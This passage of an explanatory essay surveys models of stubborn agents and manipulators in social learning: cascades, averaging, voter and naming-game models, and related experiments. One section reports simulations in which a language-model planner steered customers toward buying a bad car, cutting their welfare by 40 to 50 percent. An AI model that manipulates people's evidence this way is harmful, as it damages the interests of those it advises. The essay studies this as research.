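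A real group would probably almost never be exactly indifferent, because the signals have to match as well as the starting beliefs. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025) allows signals about good and bad items to differ in quality. When both are right 70 percent of the time, the group reaches the correct cascade with probability 0.84. When the two qualities differ very slightly, the probability is close to 0.75, because one action now outweighs the other and equal numbers of each no longer cancel out. Slightly improving only the signals about bad items can therefore leave the group worse off.

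Bikhchandani and colleagues remark in their survey that small changes to the model would remove ties and leave similar results. That is true of the main conclusion, that cascades form and are often wrong, but not of absolute backfire. The modest fall from 15.5 to 13.8 percent occurs in a perfectly balanced group, and a slightly unbalanced group will show either a much larger fall or none.

Marginal backfire depends less on these assumptions. With the follow-the-crowd rule, a bad item still drops from 31.8 to 19.0 percent at the 31.4 percent threshold. With the 51 percent starting belief, the threshold moves to about 33.5 percent, but the drop is still large. Marginal backfire happens because cascades take a whole number of purchases, and neither change affects that.

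### Evidence of many strengths

In the model so far, every private signal is equally strong. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen let signals vary in strength and include "crazy" agents, who ignore the evidence when they act. They prove that noise from these agents does not affect long-run learning. A short calculation shows why, and also what causes backfire in the two-valued model.

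The argument uses the likelihood ratio of the observed history, which is its probability if the item is bad divided by its probability if the item is good. When the item is good, this ratio averages exactly 1 at every step, because multiplying each history's ratio by its probability under a good item gives its probability under a bad item, and those probabilities add up to 1. The average is still 1 with manipulators present, as long as learners know what share of agents are manipulators.

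Now let λ be the factor by which the strongest possible private signal moves the odds. Ordinary agents stop responding to their signals once the ratio is below 1/λ or above λ. Suppose that signal strengths vary smoothly, in such a way that the ratio creeps up to one of these limits without jumping over it. This is the case in which herds form but cascades never begin. If w is the chance that the group ends up refusing a good item, the average has to satisfy

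(1 − w)/λ + wλ = 1, which gives w = 1/(1 + λ).

The group's long-run error rate does not depend on the share of manipulators. With λ at 7/3, the group ends up wrong 30 percent of the time whether manipulators are absent, rare or nearly the whole group, so neither kind of backfire occurs in the long run.

Both kinds of backfire arise because two-valued signals move the ratio in large steps that overshoot the limit. In the model without manipulators, a lead of two leaves the ratio at λ² or 1/λ², so the error is 1/(1 + λ²), or 15.5 percent. Manipulators change how far the ratio overshoots. After one purchase and two refusals in a slightly suspicious group, a refusal cascade begins with the ratio barely past λ, on about half the evidence it would otherwise need. At the 31.4 percent threshold, two purchases are no longer enough to start a cascade, and a third carries the ratio well past the limit,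 so purchase cascades become rarer but are based on stronger evidence.

Sudden drops therefore disappear when signals are smooth enough to prevent jumps. Groups whose evidence comes in several grades fall between that case and two-valued signals. Finer grades should mean smaller jumps and smaller drops, but *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* doesn't establish how quickly they shrink. Poojary and Berry point out that the paper also doesn't examine how the outcome changes with the share of crazy agents.

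When private signals can be arbitrarily strong, wrong herds can't last, even with manipulators, as long as their share is known and below 100 percent. Eventually an ordinary agent gets evidence strong enough to contradict the crowd and refuses to buy, and that refusal is informative however many planted purchases surround it. Manipulators can then only delay a correct herd, but the delay may be long. Smith and Sørensen show that when a correct herd is inevitable, the average time until it starts is infinite unless some signals settle the question outright. A group of fifty or a hundred agents could finish its work while still following a planted error.

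Ordinary agents who want different things create another obstacle to learning. If some prefer to buy when the item is of one type and others when it is of the opposite type, the record can reach a point where nobody can draw a firm conclusion from it. Both actions then continue indefinitely, and each group of agents stays split between them. Calibrated learners can allow for the noise a stubborn agent adds to the record, because its action never depends on the evidence. But agents with opposed tastes respond to the evidence in opposite directions, and their responses can cancel out.

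### Manipulators on both sides

When some planted agents always refuse, as in Han's version of the model, the drops in the bad item's chance get shallower, and its curve gets smoother as the share of refusers rises from 5 to 20 percent. In a random-walk calculation with p = 0.7, the bad item's chance falls by 15.1 percentage points at the first large threshold when there are no refusers. It falls by about 8.2 points when 5 percent of agents always refuse, 7.2 points when 10 percent do, and 6.1 points when 20 percent do.

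Just 5 percent of opponents remove almost half the drop. When only buyers are planted, two purchases at this threshold exactly offset one refusal. A group that has seen two purchases and a refusal is then back at zero, with the same requirement as at the start, so many different histories cross the threshold together. Once some refusals are planted too, a refusal counts for less than 1 and these histories no longer coincide. Their contributions to the drop spread over nearby shares, so the curve looks smoother.

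Opponents also matter when both shares are very small, since the outcome then depends on the ratio between them. If planted buyers are more than twice as common as planted refusers, suspicion falls mainly on purchases and the bad item wins about 13.8 percent of the time. If the two are equally common, their effects cancel and the bad item wins 15.5 percent of the time. If refusers are more than twice as common as buyers, suspicion falls mainly on refusals and the bad item wins about 24.9 percent of the time.

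So the more numerous side is penalized more. A few planted refusers, meant to protect the group from a bad item, make the group more likely to buy one. By the same logic, an operator who sends buyers into a group already suspicious of planted refusals can undermine its own aim more than it would in a neutral group. If the buyers come to outnumber the refusers by more than two to one, the chance that the group buys the bad item falls from 24.9 to 13.8 percent.

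### Manipulators that adapt

A stubborn agent takes the same action even when that action has stopped helping, while someone who can watch the group and respond has more options. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an adaptive planner who controls how accurate each agent's private signal is. Its main example is a recommendation system that writes to customers one at a time.

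In the model, agents decide in sequence whether to take an action that is right in one state of the world and wrong in the other. Before each agent acts, a planner sets the chance that the agent's signal will be correct, from 50 to 100 percent, and is penalized for departing from a baseline p. The planner knows no more about the truth than the agents do. It can't lie or withhold bad news, and everyone sees the accuracy it has chosen. An altruistic planner wants agents to be right. A biased planner, like a manipulator, wants them to take one particular action whatever the truth.

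Suppose the public belief is 60 percent that the biased planner's preferred action is correct, and the next agent's signal has a baseline accuracy of 70 percent. The agent then follows its signal and takes the preferred action with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the signal's accuracy is below 60 percent, the agent rationally ignores it and always takes the preferred action. The agent hasn't been deceived, but its chance of being right falls from 70 to 60 percent. Later agents also learn nothing from its action, so the public belief stays at 60 percent.

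The paper's main theorem on biased planners shows that the best policy changes with the public belief:

- When the belief is firmly on either side, the planner leaves accuracy at the baseline, because agents will follow the crowd anyway or because changing their minds would cost too much.
- When the group is close to settling on the unwanted action, the planner may pay for better signals, since only a convincing surprise could turn the group around.
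- When the belief is uncertain but somewhat unfavourable, the planner keeps signals just informative enough to affect actions, or better.
- When the belief slightly favours its action, the planner keeps or improves accuracy in the hope of strengthening it.
- When the belief favours its action more clearly but could still be overturned, the planner blurs the signals so that agents stop listening to them.

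The altruistic planner's best policy is to pay for perfect signals when the group is most uncertain, if they are affordable, and to stop paying when the belief is strong. In between, it buys just enough accuracy for each agent's action to keep revealing its signal, which holds off a cascade. The proof relies on another theorem, which states that the value of this planner's position is a convex function of the public belief.

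Absolute backfire can't happen, on average over good and bad states, to a biased planner that follows its best policy. The planner can always leave every signal at the baseline without penalty, so its best policy does at least as well as not interfering. Stubborn agents have no such option, and in a calibrated group the possibility that they are present works against them. But the planner alters evidence, and agents can see its interference, so they know exactly how much to trust each signal. The comparison therefore doesn't show that planted agents would escape suspicion if they became more flexible.

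Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played all the parts. One model acted as the planner, others acted as customers deciding whether to buy a new car, and another wrote messages about the car with the accuracy the planner had chosen. Compared with what Bayes' rule requires, the customers reacted too little to messages that agreed with their beliefs and too much to messages that contradicted them, so it took a stronger public belief to start a cascade.

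The planner's choices nonetheless resembled the theoretical optimum and were within 10 percent of it for most levels of public belief. The differences often suited the customers' habits. For instance, the planner reduced its spending gradually as the belief grew stronger, which makes sense when a surprising message can still change a confident customer's mind. The policy that is best against perfectly rational agents did less well against these customers. When the car was bad and the planner wanted sales, both the theoretical and the language-model planner reduced the customers' welfare by 40 to 50 percent. The simulations had no human participants, and the customers were told how accurate their signals were, so the results don't show whether language models discount a source that may have been planted.

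In the sequential model, an operator could also adapt by changing the number of stubborn agents, and the effect depends on whether the learners know about the change. Suppose the share of stubborn agents is just above the 31.4 percent threshold, where a bad item wins 21.5 percent of the time. If the operator cuts the share to 30 percent and the learners know it, the bad item's chance of winning rises to 34.9 percent. If they don't know, they discount purchases as much as before but see fewer of them, and the chance falls to about 20.1 percent. Secretly adding stubborn agents, by contrast, always helps the manipulators. The drops at such thresholds are therefore a weak deterrent when nobody can check how many stubborn agents the operator uses, and learners who understand this have reason to assume a larger share than they can observe.

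The table sets out what happens to each kind of backfire when one assumption fails and the others hold.

| Assumption | What replaces it | Absolute backfire | Marginal backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners know the manipulator share | They assume there are no manipulators | Disappears | Disappears |
| | They assume a fixed share above zero | Can remain, because suspicion alone causes it | Disappears |
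| Own signals break ties | A coin toss or the crowd breaks them | Grows at small shares | Remains |
| The group has no initial leaning | It leans slightly towards the manipulators' action | Grows, and occurs at almost every share | Remains |
| | It leans slightly against their action | Disappears | Remains |
| Signals have one strength | Strength varies smoothly up to a limit, and cascades never begin | Disappears in the long run | Disappears in the long run |
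| | Strength has no limit | Disappears in the long run, though errors may persist for a long time | Disappears in the long run |
| All manipulators push one action | Some push the opposite action | Depends at small shares on which side is more numerous | Remains, with smaller and more scattered drops |
| Manipulators cannot adapt | A planner openly adjusts the accuracy of signals | Disappears on average if the planner chooses well | Does not apply, as there is no manipulator share |

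## When does stubbornness win instead?

Agents in the sequential model act once and try to infer the evidence behind each earlier choice. In some other models, agents exchange views many times and update by a simple rule, without considering why others hold the views they state. A stubborn agent in such a group can gradually win over everyone else, and adding more stubborn agents either helps their cause or makes no difference.

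### Averaging with a member who never moves

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the best-known rule of this kind in 1974. Each agent holds a number, such as an estimate of a price, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. The weights represent trust and never change.

Suppose A, B and C are estimating a quantity whose true value is 20. A starts at 10, B at 30 and C at 80. If each adopts the average of all three estimates, they agree on 40 after one round and stay there. C's error raises the group's estimate above the true value, even though C has no more influence than A or B.

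Suppose C repeats 80 in every round. A and B still reach 40 after the first round, but in the second they average 40, 40 and 80 to get 53.3. The table shows their numbers in later rounds. Its last two columns show a variant in which B cannot hear C and averages only A's number and its own.

| Round | A, if both hear C | B, if both hear C | A, if only A hears C | B, if only A hears C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
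| Start | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 30 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 52.2 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 56.9 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 60.7 | 51.1 |
| 10 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 68.4 |

After the first round, A and B close a third of the remaining distance to 80 each round if both hear C, and a sixth if only A does. Either way they end up at 80. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves that this happens in a group of any size, as long as at least one ordinary agent gives the stubborn agent some weight and the ordinary agents can all influence one another, directly or through others.

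The group can come to rest only at C's view. An ordinary agent stops moving only when its number equals the average of the numbers it listens to. For the agent furthest from C's view, this requires all its sources to be equally far away, and the same must then hold for their sources. This chain eventually reaches an agent that listens to C, whose distance is zero, so the furthest distance must be zero too.

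C wins because A and B give it the same weight every round. Its 80 contains no more information in the tenth round than in the first, but they count it again each time as if it were new. Their own starting estimates enter the calculation only once, and further averaging dilutes them. Giving C a smaller fixed weight, however small, delays its win but doesn't prevent it. In a group of 100 that weights everyone equally, the others close 1 percent of their gap to a single stubborn agent each round, so they take about 69 rounds to close half of it.

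Stubbornness still wins when agents see only one another's yes-or-no actions, not their numerical leanings. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' model of this case, each agent says yes with a probability equal to its current leaning, then shifts that leaning towards the actions it has seen. If one agent always says no, the probability that any other agent says yes shrinks towards zero.

These results matter because averaging is otherwise a good way to pool evidence. In a large network of honest agents where nobody is too central, repeated averaging brings everyone close to the truth. Averaging also describes people's behavior reasonably well, according to experiments cited in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024).

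*Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) shows that a small change to the averaging rule can limit a stubborn agent's influence. An agent stays where it is if its value is within a set tolerance of its neighbours' average. Otherwise it moves only as far as it must to get within that tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1, and a long line of agents all hold the correct value of 20 except for one stubborn agent at 80. Plain averaging would eventually take the whole line to 80. Under the changed rule, only the seven nearest agents on each side move, and the rest stay at 20.

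The protection comes from distance, so it does little for a small group. If A and B use the same tolerance and both hear C, they end up at 78. The proof by Amir and colleagues also requires that the number of agents within a given number of steps not grow too quickly as the steps increase, which rules out many networks with short paths between everyone.

### Copying one neighbour at a time

In the voter model, agents hold one of two opinions instead of a number. At each step, a randomly chosen agent adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (Mobilia, 2003) places one zealot in an infinite grid of such agents, starting from an even split. This zealot is slightly less than stubborn, because it can copy a neighbour like any other agent, but it also switches back to its favoured opinion without copying anyone. The review *Opinion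 dynamics* (2025) notes that "zealot" originally meant a biased agent like this one, not necessarily one that never changes its opinion.

On a line or a flat grid, every agent's chance of sharing the zealot's opinion approaches 100 percent, though this may take a very long time. On a line, the gap to 100 percent halves each time the elapsed time quadruples, while on a flat grid, halving the gap requires roughly squaring the elapsed time. In three dimensions, the zealot's influence fades with distance and never wins everyone over. In one of Mobilia's examples, an agent about three grid spacings away ends up with a 51.7 percent chance of holding the zealot's opinion, barely more than the 50 percent it started with.

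The difference comes from where opinions originate. An agent copied its opinion from a neighbour, which had copied it from another, and so on. Traced backwards, this chain is a random walk across the grid. In one or two dimensions, the walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three it may never do so. In a finite group whose members are all connected, the walk always reaches the zealot, so a single stubborn agent always wins in the end.

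### When stubborn agents disagree

Two stubborn agents with opposite opinions prevent agreement. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia and colleagues, 2007) studies groups with stubborn agents on both sides, in which anyone can copy anyone. With one stubborn agent on each side, every possible split of the ordinary agents is equally likely in the long run, from none holding a given opinion to all holding it, whatever the group's size. With more stubborn agents on both sides, opinion fluctuates less. With 16 on each side, support for either opinion in a large group typically differs from 50% by about 9 percentage points.

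If the sides are unequal, each side's average support equals its share of the stubborn agents. With three stubborn agents against one, the larger side averages 75 percent support, and adding a fourth raises that to 80 percent. Another stubborn agent always helps its own side, so marginal backfire doesn't occur.

*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) extends this to opinions that can take any value. Agents meet in pairs at random times, and an ordinary agent moves part of the way towards the opinion of whoever it meets. In the paper's simplest example, one ordinary agent keeps meeting two stubborn ones, who hold 0 and 1, and moves halfway to their opinion each time. If it starts at 0.5, meeting the agent at 1 moves it to 0.75, and then meeting the agent at 0 moves it to 0.375. Its opinion never settles, and over time is equally likely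 to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5.

If two ordinary agents stand in a line between the stubborn ones, both of their opinions keep fluctuating, but the agent nearer the stubborn agent at 0 averages a third and the other averages two thirds. These averages follow from the same kind of backward random walk as in the voter model. An ordinary agent's long-run average opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions, where each weight is the chance that the walk reaches that stubborn agent first. The ordinary agents' starting opinions have no effect on these averages, however good the evidence behind them was.

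The fluctuations come from the random meetings. When agents instead respond continuously to all their neighbours, as in Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo's (2019) *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation*, a group with two opposed stubborn agents settles into a fixed spread of opinions. The spread is wider if the network divides into tight communities and narrower if it has many shortcuts.

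The ordinary agents' own evidence stops influencing their opinions because nothing in the model makes them keep giving it weight. In the related Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents always keep some weight on their starting opinions, so a lone stubborn agent can move them only part of the way toward its own opinion.

### Learning the truth and then forgetting it

Ordinary agents in these models get evidence at the start, if at all. Even a steady supply of new evidence would protect them only for a time, as Vial and Subramanian (2022) show in *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents*.

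Their example is an election in which some fraction θ of news stories favours one candidate. Each agent keeps separate tallies of favourable and unfavourable stories and estimates θ as the favourable share. In every round it adds one new story, then mixes its tallies with the average of its neighbours' tallies, giving the neighbours a fixed weight w. Stubborn agents always report zero favourable stories and as many unfavourable ones as an honest agent could have. Vial and Subramanian prove that if every ordinary agent hears from some stubborn agent, directly or through others, all estimates eventually go to zero, even though genuine stories keep arriving.

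Whether the group is right at a given moment depends on two quantities. One is T, the number of rounds so far. The other is b, the average share of stubborn agents among the sources an agent listens to, with more weight on agents that many others hear. In large random networks, the outcome depends on their product:

- If T × b is close to zero, a typical agent's estimate is close to the truth, θ.
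- If T × b is very large, the estimate is close to zero.
- If T × b approaches a fixed value c, the estimate approaches θ × (1 − e^(−cw)) / (cw).

A backward walk again explains this. Part of an agent's tally came from its neighbours, part of theirs came from their own neighbours, and so on. Each step back has a chance b of landing on a stubborn agent, where the walk ends. The chance of avoiding stubborn agents for T steps is about e^(−Tb), which starts near 1 and falls towards zero as T grows.

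Suppose that 80 percent of stories are favourable, agents give their neighbours a weight of 0.9 and stubborn agents make up 1 percent of sources. The formula gives an estimate of about 0.77 after 10 rounds, 0.53 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. The agents nearly learn the truth and then, in Vial and Subramanian's word, "forget" it. A test that stopped after 10 rounds would have passed this group as safe. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because the theorem concerns networks that grow without limit, with the number of rounds rising no faster than the logarithm of their size.

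Adding stubborn agents does more damage, but with diminishing returns. After 100 rounds, doubling their share of sources lowers the estimate from 0.53 to 0.37, and tripling the share lowers it to 0.28. Vial and Subramanian find that an adversary with a limited number of stubborn agents should aim them at members who have many listeners but few sources themselves.

### Critical mass in the naming game

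Some groups need to agree on a convention, where no option is truer than another. Ye and Zino give the example of pedestrians on a crowded pavement, for whom keeping left works as well as keeping right if everyone does the same. A minority of stubborn agents can overturn such a convention, but often only if the minority is large enough.

The naming game is the standard model. Each agent keeps a list of names for the same object. At every step, a random speaker says one name from its list to a random listener. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it. Stubborn agents, also called committed agents, have one name and never add or delete any.

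Suppose a committed minority uses a new name and everyone else uses the old one. A majority agent that hears the new name remembers both, but deletes the new one if it next hears the old one. A small minority therefore loses most of its converts before they can spread the name. Above a threshold size, the minority gains converts faster than the majority wins them back. This threshold is about 9.79 percent of the group when any agent can meet any other, according to Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*. The time to full agreement grows only with the logarithm of the group's size above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group with too small a minority in effect never switches.

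Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, derive the threshold exactly for a simpler version in which only the listener updates. If m is the committed share, the share of agents who know only the old name settles at

[2(1 − m) + √(m² − 14m + 1)] / 3.

This is about 82 percent when m is 5 percent, and about 62 percent when m is 7.18 percent. Above that threshold, which is exactly 7 − 4√3, the expression under the root is negative, so no such resting point exists and the old name dies out. Adding a few stubborn agents can thus turn failure into total success, whereas at the thresholds of the sequential model, adding a few abruptly lowers their chances.

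The critical mass also depends on which agents are committed. Mistry and colleagues let agents differ widely in how often they speak, and find that the threshold stays at about 7 percent if the committed agents are a random sample. If the committed agents are the most talkative ones, the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent in theory and 0.2 percent in simulations. A network split into two loosely connected communities is harder to tip.

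In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested critical mass with people. They placed 194 people in 10 online groups, where pairs of members tried to give the same name to a pictured face and earned money if they matched. Once a group had settled on a name, a committed minority working for the researchers, making up 15 to 35 percent of the group, began to push a different one. Minorities larger than a tipping point near 25 percent changed the convention, while smaller ones failed.

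That is well above the 10 percent of the basic naming game, where hearing another name twice can be enough to make an agent drop one it has long used. In Centola and colleagues' model, people remember several past rounds and use the name they have heard most often. Longer memories raise the threshold. Ten groups can show that a tipping point exists, but they locate it only roughly, and it may differ in other populations, including the groups of language models that researchers have since tested.

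### What asking about motives would change

In all these models, ordinary agents respond to what a stubborn agent says but ignore the fact that it never changes. In the earlier example with A, B and C, A and B would do better if they used that fact. Suppose they know that every honest member averages. An honest C would have moved to 40 after the first round, so when C says 80 again, A and B can tell that it isn't honest. They can then drop C's number, go back to their own starting estimates and agree on 20, which is correct. This leaves C worse off than if it had moved to 40 with the others.

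This reasoning can fail because an honest expert with excellent evidence might also refuse to change its view. A and B therefore need some idea of how much better informed C could be than they are. If they assume that every stubborn agent is a manipulator, they will ignore an honest expert who has the best evidence in the group.

Even if A and B judge C correctly, C only fails to influence them, since they would also have reached 20 without C. For absolute backfire, agents must also suspect honest agents. This happens in the sequential model, where each agent acts only once, so a manipulator can't expose itself by repetition. Under DeGroot averaging, a stubborn agent can't reduce the weight given to honest agents, because the weights are fixed.

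Conventions are different again, because a manipulator's motives hardly matter. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, a participant who worked out that some partners were plants would still have earned money by matching them. Participants needed to predict which name the next partner would say, and a plant's choice is unusually easy to predict. Ordinary agents therefore have little reason to discount manipulators, even when they know some are present. This applies to a group of AI agents choosing a common file format. But a group deciding whether a piece of code is safe has a fact to get right, so it has reason to ask who is vouching for the code.

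## In what other ways can persistence defeat itself?

Stubborn agents can also defeat themselves in groups where nobody suspects manipulation. For example, they can pull their nearest followers so far that everyone else stops listening to those followers, or fail to react when another agent takes advantage of them. Most of these effects only shrink what manipulators gain. Absolute backfire is rarer, and the clearest case involves agents that learn from their own rewards.

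### Losing contact with the moderates

In the averaging models, ordinary agents keep listening to the same neighbours however far apart their views are. In the bounded confidence model, which Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause introduced, agents ignore opinions too far from their own. Each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1, and in every round it moves to the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of its own. Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, adds a group of radicals who share one opinion and never move, and finds that a larger group sometimes wins fewer followers.

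In a small example of this, opinions run from 0 to 100, radicals are at 90, and agents listen to anyone within 20 points. Three ordinary agents, A, B and C, start at 75, 56 and 40. A hears the radicals and B, B hears A and C, and C hears only B.

With one radical, A moves to 73.7, the average of 75, 56 and 90, while B moves to 57 and C to 48. A still listens to both B and the radical, and over the next few rounds it pulls B and C up until they listen to the radical too. All three end up at 90.

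With two radicals, A averages 75, 56 and two 90s and moves to 77.75. B moves to 57 as before, so the two are 20.75 points apart and stop listening to each other. A joins the radicals, and B and C settle together at 52.5.

| Number of radicals | A ends at | B and C end at | Followers won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 3 |
| 2 | 90 | 52.5 | 1 |

This is marginal backfire. Adding the second radical loses the group two followers but still leaves it with one, which is more than none. However, B and C end up further from the radicals' position than they would have with no radicals, because they have lost A, who would have pulled their average up.

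Hegselmann simulated 50 ordinary agents with evenly spaced opinions and a group of radicals with opinion 0.9, varying the number of radicals from 1 to 50 and the listening distance from 0.01 to 0.5. At some distances, adding radicals slightly but clearly reduces the number of followers. At others, a few radicals win no followers, a somewhat larger group suddenly wins everyone, and a still larger group wins fewer. The model treats a charismatic leader as one person with the weight of several radicals, so more charisma can also mean fewer followers.

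In a second version, ordinary agents also average their listening distances. Radicals listen to nobody, so their distance is zero, and contact with them makes other agents less open-minded. This hurts the radicals because their new followers and the moderates become less able to hear each other. The radicals can win everyone only if the group starts out much more open-minded.

Hegselmann ran each combination only once, always from the same evenly spaced opinions, and warned that clusters and gaps in real opinions might matter. He also didn't test whether the pattern depends on the ratio of radicals to ordinary agents or on their absolute numbers. Absolute backfire in the number of followers could hardly have appeared, since almost nobody would end up at exactly 0.9 without radicals there.

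How well a stubborn group does depends on its opinion as well as its size. Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, put competing stubborn groups into a model of this kind. In many cases, the most successful group was of intermediate size and held an opinion somewhere between the extreme and the center. Small changes in the settings could move all the ordinary agents from one stubborn group to the other.

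Agents can also replace their contacts. In *Zealotry Effects on Opinion Dynamics in the Adaptive Voter Model*, Klamser, Wiedermann and colleagues (2017) simulated 800 agents with an average of four links each and about 80 different opinions. Agents sometimes copied a neighbour's opinion, as in the ordinary voter model, and sometimes replaced their link to that neighbour with a link to an agent who already agreed with them. Eight agents were zealots who never changed their opinion.

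When agents replaced a link in only 4 percent of steps, the zealots' opinion spread to about 98 percent of the network. Above about 45 percent, the network broke into separate groups of like-minded agents. At 96 percent, the groups that shared the zealots' opinion were typically about as small as the original group of zealots.

Tie-cutting reduces the zealots' gain but doesn't make their persistence backfire. Adding zealots or giving them more links still helps them. Twenty extra links per zealot increased their opinion's reach about fivefold near the point where the network breaks up, and nearly doubled it far beyond that point. Zealots could also resist isolation by using their new links to connect to agents who disagreed with them. The network then held together until agents were replacing links in about 77 percent of steps. Ordinary agents in this model choose which link to drop at random,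 so the results don't show what would happen if they dropped neighbours for being stubborn.

### Promoting a worse option

Stubborn agents can draw attention to an option but can't improve it. In 2008, the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts published an experiment that tested how long false popularity lasts. Visitors to a website could listen to, rate and download 48 unfamiliar songs. They also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

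After a start-up period, the researchers reversed the ranking in two separate groups of visitors. The most popular song swapped download counts with the least popular one, the second with the 47th, and so on. They used the downloads of other visitors, who saw no counts, as a measure of quality.

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the better song had received the lower count. In every one of those pairs, the weaker song's false lead shrank during the rest of the experiment. The song that had fallen from first place to last was already slightly ahead of its rival among the later visitors in one group, by 75 downloads to 74, and well ahead in the other, by 99 to 58. Some weaker songs still had more downloads in total when the experiment ended, so the recovery was incomplete. Salganik and Watts also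 reported that the false ranking reduced the total number of downloads, which would matter to an operator who wanted to sell music in general rather than one particular song.

One reason for the recovery may be that popularity affects only part of the decision. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) analysed 14,000 users of a similar music site and found that download counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after listening to it. A false count could therefore get a weak song heard without making listeners more likely to download it.

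A worse option keeps its false lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as their predecessors did. Van de Rijt describes an option that 15 percent of people would choose on their own but 95 percent of the first choosers happened to pick. If newcomers end up halfway between their own preferences and the record, 55 percent of the next group choose it. If that group is as large as the first, the record falls to 75 percent, which gives the following group less reason to copy it. Over time, the option's share drops back towards 15 percent.

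Other experiments fit this pattern, including one by Jacob Goeree and colleagues that closely resembles the sequential model. Participants each drew a ball from one of two urns and guessed which urn it came from after seeing all the earlier guesses. When about 90 percent of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of the next ones were wrong, and when about 64 percent were wrong, 57 percent of the next ones were. People gave their own evidence more weight than they should in theory, so wrong majorities shrank instead of becoming cascades.

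Van de Rijt then ran a longer online experiment with seven choices, including pictures, music and a visual test. It gave the less popular option in each pair a false lead at the start. In every trial, the option that people preferred when choosing alone eventually took the lead.

But a false ranking is a single intervention, whereas stubborn agents keep choosing the same option. Suppose 10 percent of the people in van de Rijt's example always pick the worse option. Its share of all choices settles at about 30 percent, and ordinary people choose it about 23 percent of the time instead of 15 percent. If 20 percent are stubborn, ordinary people choose it about 29 percent of the time. Adding manipulators therefore still helps them, although quality limits their gain.

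*How Social Network Structure Impacts the Ability of Zealots to Promote Weak Opinions* reaches a similar result for the voter model. In that paper, Tunstall (2024) supposes that agents are less likely to adopt the zealots' opinion than its rival when they meet both. If the weak opinion has F times the pull of the other, and zealots make up a share z of a large group in which anyone can copy anyone, its long-run share is

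z / (1 − F), up to a maximum of 100 percent.

A better rival opinion can limit the influence of a few zealots, but enough zealots can overcome it. When F is 0.8, zealots who make up 5 percent of the group bring the weak opinion's share to 25 percent. When they make up 20 percent, everyone adopts it.

Extra promotion may still add little. Van de Rijt and colleagues gave new crowdfunding projects zero, one or four donations. Projects given four later received about eight times as many further donations as projects given none. They received only about twice as many as projects given one, and that difference could have been chance. In a similar test, product reviews given four positive ratings later attracted slightly fewer than reviews given one.

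Attempts to suppress something may come closer to absolute backfire. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave more than 100,000 website comments a fake positive vote, a fake negative vote or neither. Fake positive votes attracted more positive votes. Fake negative votes attracted some further negative votes but even more positive ones, and these comments ended with slightly higher scores than comments that received no fake vote. The difference was too small to rule out chance, and a single fake vote is a weak test of persistence.

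### Consistency and rigidity

The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another, after they had heard several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37 percent of the time, according to van de Rijt's summary. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure dropped to 9 percent. A manipulator that depends on unanimous support can therefore lose most of its influence to a single dissenter.

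Stubborn people in a minority have a harder task, but persistence can help them. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and colleagues, two actors in each group of six called blue slides green. The other four people said "green" about 8 percent of the time when the actors always did so, but only about 1 percent when the actors were inconsistent.

Gabriel Mugny later distinguished consistency from rigidity. A consistent minority holds to its main position but can give way on lesser points, while a rigid one refuses every compromise. Mugny found that rigid minorities could come across as dogmatic and have less direct influence, though they may still win over more people than if they said nothing. Many studies have found that consistent minorities can be persuasive. Moscovici's laboratory also made a bolder claim, that a minority can change the colours people actually see, but attempts to replicate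 it have had mixed results.

### Groups that trust mainly themselves or mainly each other

The effect of a persistent message also depends on where agents get their information. In *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?*, Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius study an outsider, such as a firm or a government, that keeps sending false news to chosen members of a network and pays for each one it reaches. Ordinary agents take the news at face value and combine it with their neighbours' beliefs by DeGroot averaging. A few other agents, called "stubborn" in the paper, protect the group because they know the truth and never change their minds.

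Groups are easiest to manipulate when their members rely partly on one another and partly on their own news. They are hard to manipulate when members rely almost entirely on one or the other.

In this example, three ordinary agents form a line. The first listens to an expert who knows the truth, the second to the first, and the third to the second. An agent acts wrongly if it gives the falsehood more than a 20 percent chance of being true. The outsider earns 1 for each agent who acts wrongly and pays 1.2 for each agent it supplies with enough false news to outweigh the genuine news. The table shows the agents' long-run beliefs.

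| Weight on own news | Agents who get false news | Belief in the falsehood, first to third agent | Agents who act wrongly | Outsider's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All three | 5%, 10%, 14% | None | −3.6 |
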